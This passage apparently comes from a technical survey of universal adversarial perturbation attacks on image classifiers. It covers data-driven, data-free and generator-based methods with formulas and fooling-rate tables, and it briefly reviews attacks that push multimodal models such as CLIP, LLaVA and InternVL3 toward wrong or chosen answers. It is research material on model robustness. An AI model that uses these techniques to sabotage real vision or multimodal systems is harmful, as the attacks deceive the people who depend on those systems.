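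| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | −0.2 |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 0.1 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 0.2 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 1.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 1.4 |

Sampling error alone could produce a gap of almost one percentage point, so only GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 show clear signs of overfitting. Changing the network lowered the fooling rate far more than changing the pictures did. The GoogLeNet pattern fooled the other five networks on only 39.2% to 46.2% of validation pictures. The GoogLeNet pattern made from 500 pictures, fewer than one per category, had a fooling rate of a little over 30%.

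Kühne and Tödtli later had trouble reproducing these rates. They also used 10,000 pictures and a budget of 10, but reached only 59% on VGG-16 and 73% on ResNet-152. Their 82% on GoogLeNet was slightly better than the original. They had to guess several undocumented settings, including which trained copies of the networks to use. Their printed pseudocode also rescales the whole pattern, whereas the original clips each value separately. If their program rescales too, one large value would shrink all the others and weaken the pattern.

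Two other groups reran the algorithm on GoogLeNet with 10,000 pictures. Liu and colleagues got 74.5%, and Zhang and colleagues got 55.0%. Four runs of nominally the same attack therefore span 27 points, more than many of the published improvements of one method over another. A data-free attack with a 65% rate would score higher than one of these runs and lower than the other three.

### Averaged steps and gradients that cancel

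Shafahi and colleagues replaced the separate DeepFool searches with the averaged gradient steps shown above. They ran both methods for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Against GoogLeNet, their method took 482 seconds instead of 9,856. It cut accuracy on validation pictures from 69.7% to 19.8%, compared with 40.7% for the original algorithm.

On the pictures used to make the attack, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 17.2%, a drop of about 60 points, compared with 50 on the validation pictures. Part of the difference arises because the network had been trained on the pictures used for the attack, so its clean accuracy on them was higher. The attack may also have overfit to them. VGG-16's accuracy under attack was almost the same on both sets (23.1% and 22.5%), but its drop was 10 points larger on the pictures used because its clean accuracy on them was higher. Testing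 the attack on a third set, taken from the network's training data but not used to make the attack, would separate the two effects.

Averaged steps have a weakness of their own, which Liu and colleagues call gradient vanishing. The sign operation discards the size of each gradient, so a large gradient in one batch and a tiny opposing one in the next cancel exactly. Their example follows four pixels through two batches:

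$$g_1 = (-0.01,\; 0.10,\; 0.05,\; 0.70), \qquad g_2 = (1.00,\; 0.02,\; 0.30,\; -0.01)$$

Two sign steps move the pixels by $(0, 2, 2, 0)$ times the step size. The first and last pixels, which have the largest gradients, end up where they started. If the attacker adds the gradients before taking the sign, the sum is $(0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69)$ and every pixel moves in the useful direction.

Larger batches make gradients steadier, but Liu and colleagues found that very large ones also weaken the attack. They suggest that large batches lead the search to a sharp peak, where the pattern works well on the pictures used but loses its effect when the pictures or the model differ slightly. Small batches add noise that helps the search leave such peaks.

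Liu and colleagues' method, stochastic gradient aggregation, is meant to combine the benefits of both. The attacker takes a batch of 250 pictures and makes a temporary copy of the pattern. For VGG-16, they update this copy 100 times, each time with 10 pictures drawn from the 250, and add up the gradients. The attacker then discards the copy and updates the real pattern once, using the sign of the sum. When Liu and colleagues kept the temporary copy instead, the attack did much worse, so the improvement doesn't come merely from calculating more gradients.

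With 10,000 pictures, aggregation raised the fooling rate on the source network, averaged over five networks, from 92.8% to 95.3%, though GoogLeNet's rate did not rise. With 500 pictures, aggregation raised the average from 63.0% to 78.6%.

### Varying the source model as well

DM-UAP, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the attacker's task harder on purpose. For each batch, the attacker first adjusts the source model's parameters $\theta$ to classify the clean pictures more confidently, then adjusts the pictures to make them easier to classify. The pattern has to raise the loss in spite of both changes:

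$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),\, y_i\right), \qquad (\theta_i^*, x_i^*) = \arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2 \le \rho \\ \|x'-x_i\|_2 \le r}} L\left(f_{\theta'}(x'),\, y_i\right)$$

The limits $\rho$ and $r$ keep the altered model and pictures close to the originals. For each batch, the attacker takes ten steps on the parameters, ten on the pictures and one on the pattern, then restores the original parameters. Both limits start small and grow with each pass, so the attacker trains the pattern on easy cases first.

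The idea is that a pattern that works only because of quirks in one set of parameters or pictures will fail once these shift a little. The attacker is in effect training on many slightly different models without having to obtain them. With the extra work, the attack takes about five times as long as plain averaged steps on VGG-16 (2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes).

### How many pictures an attack needs

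Zhang and colleagues ran six methods with 10,000 pictures and with 500, using a budget of 10 in both cases. Their headline gain of 12.1 points over gradient aggregation with 500 pictures is based on average success across the source network and four others. The table below includes only attacks on the source model itself and averages the validation fooling rates over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. It leaves out the one method that trains a generator. AT-UAP is an earlier method that adjusts the pictures but not the model.

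| Method | 10,000 pictures | 500 pictures | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, rerun | 69.4% | 27.1% | 42.3 |
| Plain averaged steps | 91.7% | 60.4% | 31.3 |
| Gradient aggregation | 94.5% | 77.9% | 16.6 |
| AT-UAP | 94.7% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 92.3% | 3.6 |

The four newer methods are within about 4 points of each other with 10,000 pictures, but 32 points apart with 500. Using only 500 pictures on ResNet-152, plain averaged steps fooled the network on 18.9% of validation pictures, while DM-UAP fooled it on 83.9%. The 500 pictures evidently contained enough information for a strong attack, but the plain method failed to extract it.

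This failure looks more like cancelling gradients than overfitting. An overfitted pattern works well on the pictures used to make it and badly on new ones, whereas a pattern from a stalled search works badly on both. These experiments report only the validation rate, so they can't directly distinguish the two, but another of their results gives indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues made patterns from AlexNet and VGG-16 together, with and without momentum, which bases each step on a running average of past gradients. With 500 pictures, momentum raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 58.5% to 86.1% without adding any new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, it raised the rate by only one percentage point.

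The number of updates may also matter, because with a fixed number of passes, using fewer pictures means making fewer updates. If Zhang and colleagues kept their standard 20 passes and batches of 125 for the smaller set, the pattern received 80 updates instead of 1,600. Shafahi and colleagues partly allowed for this when they varied the number of pictures for another network, Inception-V3. They made 100 passes through 500 pictures but only 10 through the largest sets.

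Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both found that success levels off beyond a certain number of pictures, although their curves average over several attacked networks. The finite-sample bound also predicts diminishing returns, but it concerns the gap between old and new pictures and doesn't account for a search that stalls.

### Which classes, labels and loss

For the 10,000-picture set, most studies draw ten pictures from each ImageNet category. A random 500 can cover at most half of the thousand categories. DM-UAP's 92.3% shows that an attack can be strong without an example from every category. Shafahi and colleagues did find that their attack improved markedly once there were more pictures than categories, but none of these experiments separates the effect of the number of pictures from that of the number of categories. That would take a series of runs with, say, 500 pictures drawn from 50,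 100 or 500 categories.

The attacker must also choose which label $y_i$ to push each picture away from. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the label that the source model gives the clean picture. This needs no human annotation and matches the fooling rate, which measures how often the attack changes that label. Shafahi and colleagues maximise the training loss, which uses the true labels, so they report accuracy. The choice affects many pictures, since VGG-16 mislabels about 19% of its training pictures and 29% of the validation set. For a mislabelled picture, raising the loss on the true label may only make the model more confident in its original wrong label instead of changing it.

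The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the label. It has no upper limit, so one picture can dominate the average. Suppose an attacker is choosing between two patterns to add to ten pictures. The first raises the loss to 100 on one picture and leaves it at 0 on the rest, for an average of 10. The second raises the loss to 5 on all ten, for an average of 5, and probably changes every predicted label. The attacker would choose the first because its average is higher. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each picture, typically at 9. The averages become 0.9 and 5, so the attacker would choose the second. In their tests on Inception-V3, the cap made the attack more successful.

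The best loss for attacking new pictures can differ from the best loss for attacking new models. Liu and colleagues compared capped cross-entropy with a loss based on the network's raw category scores, using patterns made on VGG-19 by gradient aggregation. Cross-entropy did slightly better on VGG-19 (97.4% compared with 96.1%), but the raw-score loss did better on GoogLeNet (57.5% compared with 51.5%).

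### Vision transformers and models that take text

Most of the networks above are convolutional, which means they scan a picture with small filters. Vision transformers instead divide the picture into patches and combine information across all of them. Zhang and colleagues made patterns on four transformers and tested them on five convolutional networks. Average fooling rates for DM-UAP ranged from 39.5% to 54.6%, and DM-UAP beat the other three methods whichever transformer the patterns were made on. These tests change the model as well as the pictures, so they don't show how well a pattern fools the transformer it was made on.

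Many models that handle both pictures and text also use transformers as their image encoders. CLIP, the best-known family of such encoders, learns to turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when a picture and caption belong together. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attack CLIP by making the numbers for a perturbed picture as different as possible from those for the clean picture, which requires no labels. They use ImageNet pictures, a budget of 12 and a pool of source encoders. At each step, the attack concentrates on the encoders that the current pattern fools least.

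Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine other encoders, seven of them transformers, and on eight picture collections. Their success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The average was 48.4% with one source encoder, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. They report that the choice of picture set made no difference and attribute the results to the encoders. An attacker who needs to reach unknown models may therefore gain more from adding source models than from adding pictures.

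Overfitting is easier to see when the attacker wants specific replies. In *Semantic Router*, the patterned border has to produce a different reply for each kind of picture. Against InternVL3, a border made from 50 driving scenes succeeded on 100% of those scenes and 61% of new ones. The gap can also grow with the number of different replies. On LLaVA, a border with two chosen replies worked almost as often on new pictures as on those used to make it, but one with five succeeded on 97% of the pictures used and 63% of new ones. A more demanding attack can therefore need a larger sample than a simple one.

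*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that answer questions about several pictures at once. It learns two patterns from 17,000 training examples on one model, Mantis-CLIP, and adds them to two of the pictures in each question. The patterns make correct answers less likely and draw the model's attention from the clean pictures to the perturbed ones, so the attacker doesn't need to alter every picture. Across seven models and five sets of questions, three of them held out, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with an average of 56.3% for the best earlier attacks.

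Oddly, the patterns worked at least as well on the six other models (71.9% to 79.9% success) as on the model they were made for (71.9%). Ishmam and colleagues define success as the share of attacked examples that produce a wrong answer. If this includes questions that a model gets wrong anyway, weaker models would appear more vulnerable. The comparison with earlier attacks is more reliable, because the same models answered the same questions.

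Attacks also carry over less well when they are closely tied to what a picture shows. *VisualJevBench* (2026) tests visible manipulations of pictures on models that give a set type of answer, such as a chosen option or a marked box. Manipulations fixed in advance on training pictures succeeded on 33.2% of unseen pictures on average. Highlights, which can distract from almost anything, reached 43.3%, and geometric distortions reached 40.9%. Fabricated visual evidence, which has to fit the scene to be convincing, reached 27.8%, and inserted text reached 20.6%.

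## How to make attacks from a model without real inputs

The attacks in the previous section all measure their progress on real pictures. Without pictures, an attacker has no labels to change and must optimise something else.

*Fast Feature Fool*, the first data-free method, targets the source network's inner layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, and a large activation usually means the layer has detected a visual feature, such as an edge or a texture. The attacker looks for a small pattern that produces large activations in many layers at once, hoping they will outweigh the activations a real photograph would produce.

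### Making every layer respond

The attacker feeds the pattern $\delta$ to the network on its own and lowers the loss

$$L(\delta) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{a}_i(\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 10$$

Here $\bar{a}_i(\delta)$ is the average activation in layer $i$, and $K$ is the number of layers the attack covers. The attack covers the convolutional layers, which extract features, but not the final layers, which turn features into a label. The search starts from random noise and changes only the pattern, not the network's parameters.

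Multiplying the layers' responses keeps one layer from dominating. Suppose one pattern gives average activations of 10 and 1 in a two-layer network, while another gives 5 and 5. Adding the activations would favour the first pattern (11 against 10), but multiplying them favours the second (25 against 10). Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, doubling any layer's response lowers the loss by the same amount, however strong that response already was.

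Mopuri and colleagues kept this idea in an improved method, GD-UAP, but replaced the average activation with the Euclidean length of the activation list, $\|a_i(\delta)\|_2$. For a given average, the length is greater when the activation is concentrated in fewer entries. The lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same average, but their lengths are 4 and 2. In a test where both versions used real pictures, the change raised the fooling rate by an average of 3.2 points over three networks. Because the objective doesn't use labels, Mopuri and colleagues could also apply it to networks that outline objects or estimate distances.

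The pattern's brightness values soon start to reach the limit of ±10. Clipping then cancels any further step outwards, and the search stalls when most values are at the limit. Halving the whole pattern lets the search continue. It brings every value between −5 and 5, which preserves the pattern's shape and gives the gradient room to change it. *Fast Feature Fool* halves the pattern every 300 steps. GD-UAP halves it only when the share of values at the limit has almost stopped growing, because a pattern halved late in the search may not return to full strength within 300 steps.

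The loss has no target value, so the attacker needs a separate rule for when to stop. GD-UAP tests the pattern every 200 or 400 steps on 1,000 pictures from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday scenes separate from ImageNet. It stops when the fooling rate no longer improves and keeps the best of the recent patterns. *Fast Feature Fool* also checks its patterns on 1,000 held-out pictures. It takes 54 to 128 seconds per network, whereas the original data-driven algorithm took one to four hours with 10,000 pictures.

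A strong response to the pattern alone doesn't guarantee an effect on photographs, because a deep network's features are not linear. Mopuri and colleagues found that in VGG-16, the shift in the photographs' features did not equal the features of the pattern alone, but the two tended to rise together during the search. The disturbance also grew from layer to layer. At the input to the final layer, a pattern made without any pictures caused a change 87% as large as the original signal, compared with 0.06% for a random pattern.

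### Noise and jigsaw images

The pattern on its own is a poor stand-in for an attacked photograph. Its values run from −10 to 10, while a photograph's run from 0 to 255, so the network is working in a very different range. In a second version of GD-UAP, the attacker adds the pattern to random noise $d$:

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{d} \log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \|a_i(d+\delta)\|_2$$

The noise follows a normal distribution with the same mean as the training data and a standard deviation that puts 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. For a mean of 127.5, the standard deviation would be about 39. The attacker also crops, blurs and rotates the noise for variety. Adding noise raised the fooling rate by an average of more than 10 percentage points across six networks.

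When Mopuri and colleagues gave the same kind of noise to the original data-driven algorithm, the resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on only 10.6% of photographs, about as often as a random pattern. They conclude that methods that try to change labels need matching data. But the poor result may be partly due to the algorithm, which stops working on an input as soon as the label changes, and the labels of noise images may be very easy to change.

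Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), had more success with noise by using a different loss. It compares the network's list of category scores for an input, $s(x)$, with the list after the attacker adds the pattern:

$$L(\delta) = \frac{s(x) \cdot s(x+\delta)}{\|s(x)\|_2 \; \|s(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

The loss is the cosine of the angle between the model's two lists of scores, one from before the pattern is added and one from after. The attacker searches for a pattern that makes this cosine as small as possible. With two categories and original scores of (3, 1), a pattern that changes the scores to (−1, 3) brings the cosine to 0 and changes the label. The loss needs no human labels, and a search of 1,000 steps takes about a minute.

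They then replaced noise with jigsaw images, artificial patchworks in which, as in photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and there is detail at several scales. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet validation pictures when the source and attacked models are the same. The averages cover AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Inputs used to make the pattern | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average of five networks |
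|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 40.3% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Flat images | 39.9% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
| Jigsaw images at one scale | 78.6% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Jigsaw images at varied scales | 87.6% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet training pictures | 90.5% | 90.2% | 94.2% |

The loss and the budget are the same throughout, so the differences should come mainly from the inputs. Jigsaw images do nearly as well as photographs on GoogLeNet but fall 25 points short on ResNet-152. Zhang, Benz and colleagues cropped, flipped and rotated just 64 photographs to make a pattern that fooled VGG-16 on 96.0% of validation pictures, compared with 89.5% for jigsaw images.

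Artificial inputs are still in use. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses noise or jigsaw images to make a pattern that protects photographs from unwanted editing by image generators. It reports that the pattern works when made without real pictures, although training on them can make the protection stronger and more consistent.

### Extracting pictures from the model

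An attacker can also get substitute pictures from the source model. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, describe a network's parameters as its memory of the training data. To draw on that memory, they start from a random picture and change it until the network is confident that it belongs to a chosen category $c$:

$$x_c = \arg\max_x \; s_c(x)$$

A class impression is a picture made by raising a category's raw score $s_c$ rather than its probability, because the probability can rise just because other scores fall. If two categories score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. If the second score drops to −1, the first category's probability rises to 95%, even though the picture shows no more evidence of that category.

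During the search, they slightly rotate, resize, crop and recolour the picture and add noise, so that the impression doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. They stop when the model's confidence reaches a value chosen at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mix of easy and hard examples. They make ten impressions for each of ImageNet's thousand categories, or 10,000 in all, which is as many images as the original data-driven algorithm usually uses.

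The class impressions contain patterns that a person can partly recognise, such as the texture of a monkey's fur. Salvatore and colleagues also started from noise and raised a network's confidence, but their results still looked like noise. The random rotations and crops used to make class impressions probably explain the difference, because they rule out images that work only with one exact arrangement of pixels.

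Mopuri, Uppala and Babu then use the impressions to train a generator whose patterns lower the network's confidence in each impression's label. Their fooling rate, averaged over six networks, was about 20 points higher than *Fast Feature Fool*'s and about 8 points lower than the original data-driven algorithm's. These comparisons don't isolate the value of class impressions, because the generator and the loss also differ. Training the same generator on 10,000 real pictures would be a cleaner test.

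The method also takes a lot of computation, since the attacker has to optimise thousands of pictures before starting on the pattern, and repeat the work for each source model. Lee and colleagues add that pictures made to suit one network's outputs can make the attack too specific to that network.

### Choosing which layers to disturb

Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP* (2023), went back to activations but changed which ones count. In the networks they attacked, a convolutional layer first computes positive and negative values, then sets the negative ones to zero. GD-UAP uses the values after this step and so ignores the negative ones. TRM-UAP uses the values before it, and tries to enlarge the positive values $c_i^+$ while shrinking the negative values $c_i^-$:

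$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \|c_i^+\|_2 \; - \; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \|c_i^-\|_2$$

A negative value close to zero may turn positive as its magnitude shrinks, and the first term then makes it grow. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. In tests on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, including the negative term raised fooling rates by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

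The numbers $m$ and $n$ set how many layers each sum covers, counting from the input. TRM-UAP leaves out the deepest layers because early layers detect general features, such as edges, that different networks are likely to share. For ResNet-152, it drops the deepest 70% of layers from the first sum and 80% from the second. If the first sum covers every layer and the second covers none, the method reduces to GD-UAP.

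During the search, the attacker adds the pattern to noise and jigsaw images that gradually become more complex. Starting with complex images would make it harder for the search to converge.

### Using the pattern as its own training data

PSP-UAP, the 2025 method by Lee and colleagues, builds on TRM-UAP but gets part of its training images from the pattern itself. They had noticed that different regions of a universal pattern can look like different objects to a network. DenseNet-121 labelled one whole pattern "safe" but labelled parts of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Each step of the search goes as follows:

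1. Add the current pattern to random noise.
2. Cut ten random regions from the result and enlarge each to full size. These are the training images $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$.
3. Add the pattern to each training image, then rotate the image by up to 6 degrees, rescale it, or divide it into four blocks and shuffle them.
4. Give more weight to the images on which the pattern has had the least effect.
5. Adjust the pattern to increase the activations, then clip it to the budget.

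For the weights, the attacker compares the network's category probabilities for a transformed training image without the pattern, $P_n$, and with it, $Q_n$:

$$w_n = \frac{1}{D_{KL}(P_n \,\|\, Q_n)}, \qquad D_{KL}(P_n \,\|\, Q_n) = \sum_c P_n(c) \log \frac{P_n(c)}{Q_n(c)}$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If it is 2 for one image and 0.1 for another, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second image counts twenty times as much. The loss is then

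$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{10} w_n \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \|a_i(T(x_n+\delta))\|_2$$

where $T$ is the rotation, rescaling or shuffling. The formula that Lee and colleagues print has $w_n$ inside the logarithm. There it would only add $\log w_n$, which has no effect on the gradient if the attacker treats the weights as fixed within a step. The version above follows their description of the loss as a product of the weights and the activations.

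Lee and colleagues found that the rotations and other changes made attacks worse when applied to plain noise but better when applied to crops of the pattern. This suggests that the crops have structure that noise lacks. That structure can only have come from the source network, since the optimisation uses no photographs.

### How much these methods know about the data

The simplest attack uses neither data nor a source model. Zhang, Benz and colleagues added a checkerboard to pictures and cut the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3%, while uniform noise left it at 67.3%. They used a budget of 25.5, about two and a half times the usual one, so these results can't be compared with the fooling rates above.

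The table puts the methods in rough order, starting with those that assume least about the attacked model's training data.

| Method | Inputs in the optimisation | Knowledge of the data behind them | Photographs used indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | None, and no source model | None | None to make the pattern |
| *Fast Feature Fool* and basic GD-UAP | The pattern alone | Size and format of the inputs | 1,000 pictures, to decide when to stop |
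| PSP-UAP | Noise and parts of the pattern | Little beyond the input format | 1,000 ImageNet training pictures, to choose settings |
| GD-UAP with noise | Noise | Mean and range of brightness | 1,000 Pascal VOC pictures, to decide when to stop |
| Jigsaw images with the cosine loss | Jigsaw images | General properties of photographs | ImageNet validation pictures, to compare kinds of input |
| TRM-UAP | Noise and jigsaw images | General properties of photographs | A substitute dataset, to decide when to stop |
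| Class impressions | Pictures extracted from the model | What the model learned about each category | None reported |
| GD-UAP with images | Training pictures | Samples of the data itself | 1,000 Pascal VOC pictures, to decide when to stop |

Attacks made with real photographs from another collection would go just above the last row. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) discusses them, along with class impressions, under the heading "Data-Free UAPs".

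Photographs can affect the result even when the optimisation doesn't use them, mainly because the source model was trained on them. Class impressions show that some of what the model learned can be recovered in a usable form. "Data-free" therefore means only that the attacker needs no photographs, since the pattern can still contain information that came from them.

Photographs play a much smaller role when the attacker uses them only to decide when to stop than in a data-driven attack, where they determine every step. If a run lasts 10,000 steps and the attacker tests the pattern on photographs every 400, the attacker uses them to choose among 25 patterns, but they don't affect how the search produces those patterns. The choice could still matter if the fooling rate peaks early and then falls.

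Tuning on real pictures can bring in more information, particularly when they come from the same collection as the test set. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 random ImageNet training pictures to choose PSP-UAP's transformations and number of training images. For each source network, they also chose the share of layers to include and a temperature, which controls how evenly the network spreads its probabilities when the attacker computes the weights. Using one temperature for all networks lowered the average fooling rate by at most 2.4 points, so tuning the temperature for each network can't explain much of PSP-UAP's success, but this test doesn't cover the other settings.

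The evidence that jigsaw images work better than noise comes from the same ImageNet validation pictures used for the final score. This reuse is unlikely to mislead when the difference is 16 points, but it would matter if someone tried many similar designs and kept the best.

### Overfitting to the source model

A pattern that maximises one network's activations may depend on quirks of that network. The usual sign is a much higher fooling rate on the source network than on others. On average, the rate falls from 69% to 45% for GD-UAP with noise, from 86% to 60% for TRM-UAP, and from 90% to 70% for PSP-UAP, though GD-UAP's figures cover a slightly different set of networks. Data-driven patterns also lose much of their effect on other networks, as the original GoogLeNet pattern did, so a drop doesn't show that the lack of data is the cause.

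A pattern can overfit to one image size, even on the network it was made for. The jigsaw-based pattern that Zhang, Benz and colleagues made for VGG-16 fooled it on 89.5% of pictures at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, but on only 54% to 65% at larger or smaller sizes. Randomly resizing the pattern during the search lowered its fooling rate at the usual size by about 3 points, but raised it at every other size they tried and, on GoogLeNet, from 49.0% to 57.0%.

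Using several source models also helps. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu trained one generator against CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 together, with class impressions made from all three. Its patterns fooled three other networks 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% to 61.5% for generators trained against only one of the source models.

A low fooling rate on the source model itself suggests that the method failed to find an effective attack on that model, rather than that the patterns overfitted to it. For example, Lee and colleagues designed a method for convolutional networks and also used it to make patterns from DeiT3, a vision transformer. Those patterns fooled DeiT3 on only 9.5% of pictures but fooled five convolutional networks on 43.1% on average, so they had not overfitted to DeiT3.

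Overfitting to the source model does no harm when that model is also the target. *LymphNode* (2026) uses GD-UAP's objective in a system for controlling access to a neural network. The objective produces a pattern that disables one known network, without using any training pictures. The pattern doesn't need to work on other networks.

When the model is fixed, the more relevant danger is that the pattern overfits to the artificial inputs. It might work well on jigsaw images but poorly on photographs because the two are too different. This could explain the 25-point shortfall on ResNet-152, or the search could have failed to find a strong pattern even for jigsaw images. Testing the pattern on fresh jigsaw images would help to distinguish these explanations, because a weak search would give a low fooling rate there too.

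## How to make attacks with a generative network

Most attacks described so far adjust the pixels of a pattern directly. An attacker can instead train a network to produce the attack. A perturbation generator outputs a small change to an existing image, while an image generator outputs an entirely new image, such as one that looks like a handwritten 7.

### Training a network to output perturbations

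Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators of both universal patterns and separate perturbations for each picture. The universal version works as follows:

1. Draw one pattern of random numbers $z$ and feed it to the generator $G$, a network with parameters $\Theta$.
2. Scale the output to fit the budget:

$$\delta = G_\Theta(z) \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|G_\Theta(z)\|_\infty}\right)$$

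3. Add $\delta$ to a batch of photographs and feed them to the source model, whose parameters stay fixed.
4. Adjust $\Theta$ to raise the cross-entropy between the model's output and the correct labels.
5. Repeat with other photographs, keeping the same $z$.

If the largest value in the output is 40 and the budget is 10, step 2 multiplies every value by 0.25. After training, the attacker needs only $\delta$ and can discard both networks. In the other version, the generator takes the photograph as input instead of $z$. The attacker then keeps the generator, which takes 0.28 milliseconds to perturb a new photograph.

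With a budget of 10, the universal patterns fooled their source models on 80.1% to 83.7% of the ImageNet validation pictures. Making a separate perturbation for each picture raised the rate from 82.7% to 98.3% on Inception-v3, but lowered it from 83.7% to 80.8% on VGG-16. A generator that can vary its output could in principle produce the same pattern for every picture, so training difficulty probably explains the lower rate on VGG-16. Adapting to the picture helped more when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. On Inception-v3, separate perturbations produced the chosen label 89.1% of the time, averaged over ten labels, compared with 52.0% for universal patterns.

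The attacks transferred unevenly to new models. Poursaeed and colleagues tested this with universal patterns limited by their overall length instead of their largest value. A pattern made on VGG-16 fooled the similar VGG-19 on 89.6% of pictures but ResNet-152 on only 52.2%. Training against both VGG networks raised the rate on ResNet-152 to just 54.1%.

### Training on paintings, comics and X-rays

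*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* changes the loss so that the generator learns from the difference between the source model's scores before and after the attack. If $a_k$ is the score for category $k$ on the clean picture and $a'_k$ the score on the perturbed one, the generator tries to raise

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses $a'_k$ alone. Suppose there are two categories and the clean scores are 4 and 1, so the model gives the correct category a probability of 95%. Early in training, the perturbation has hardly changed the scores. The slope of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the correct score is then $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$, so the generator gets only a weak training signal. Both score differences are near 0, so the slope of the relative loss is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, ten times as large.

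A generator trained on paintings with ResNet-152 as its source model fooled VGG-16 on 87.0% of ImageNet validation pictures when it used the relative loss, compared with 79.2% when it used ordinary cross-entropy. In another test, the experimenters split ImageNet's categories into halves and trained separate classifiers on each. Attacks made with the relative loss again transferred better to categories the generator had not been trained on.

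The table shows how the training pictures affected the fooling rate on ImageNet validation pictures, with a budget of 10. In each column heading, the source model comes before the attacked model.

| Generator's training pictures | VGG-16 on itself | VGG-16 on ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 on itself | ResNet-152 on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (80,000) | 99.6% | 47.9% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| Comics (50,000) | 99.8% | 58.2% | 94.2% | 88.9% |
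| ImageNet (1.2 million) | 99.8% | 52.6% | 99.0% | 95.4% |

When the attacked model is VGG-16 itself, the rates are so close to 100% that a difference between the training sets might not show. A difference would be easier to see with a smaller budget of 7, but ImageNet photographs still had no consistent advantage. On Inception-v3, the generator reached 98.9% when trained on comics, 98.0% when trained on paintings, and 91.0% when trained on ImageNet.

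The source model's training data mattered much more than the generator's. The experimenters also trained generators against ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. When the training pictures were paintings, the generator trained against ChexNet fooled DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, on 29.0% of photographs, while the one trained against ResNet-152 fooled it on 75.2%. ChexNet has the same architecture as DenseNet-121, which should have helped the attack if anything. A generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet reached 20.5%, only slightly above the 17.1% for random noise. The headline rate of about 99% on natural photographs therefore depends on a source model that learned from natural photographs, even if the generator did not.

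Longer training made the generator better at fooling ordinary classifiers but worse at fooling those trained to resist attacks, so the experimenters stopped training early when targeting the resistant ones. If they used the attacked models to decide when to stop, those models no longer count as unseen.

### Imitating pictures of a chosen category

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) train a generator to perturb pictures so that the source model responds to them as it does to real pictures of a target category, such as fire trucks. They argue that just raising the model's score for the label "fire truck" ties the attack to that model's boundaries between categories, which differ from model to model.

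During training, they pair each perturbed picture $x'$ with a real picture $x_t$ from the target category. If $p(x)$ is the source model's output for a picture, converted to probabilities, the generator lowers

$$L = D_{KL}\left(p(x') \,\|\, p(x_t)\right) + D_{KL}\left(p(x_t) \,\|\, p(x')\right)$$

A model might give a real picture of a fire truck a probability of 85% for "fire truck" and 10% for "tow truck". The loss falls as the model's probabilities for a perturbed picture approach both numbers, whereas an ordinary targeted loss would push "fire truck" towards 100%. Naseer and colleagues apply the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured pictures, and add a term that makes the similarities among perturbed pictures resemble those among real pictures of the target category.

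The test used ten target categories, with 49,950 validation pictures for each and a budget of 16. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the attack produced the chosen label on 78.2% to 81.6% of pictures across four other networks, compared with 64.6% to 73.6% for the relative loss. VGG-19 was a weaker source, but the improvement over the relative loss was proportionally larger, with success rates of 27.2% to 45.9% compared with 5.7% to 16.3%.

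Replacing the photographs to be perturbed with paintings made little difference. With paintings and ResNet-50 as the source, the rates on the other four networks were 73.1% to 84.8%. But the attacker still needs examples of the target category, and Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 ImageNet photographs for each category. The loss doesn't require a source model trained with labels, so they also used one trained without them. Attacks made with it transferred better than those the two earlier generator methods made with a source model trained with labels.

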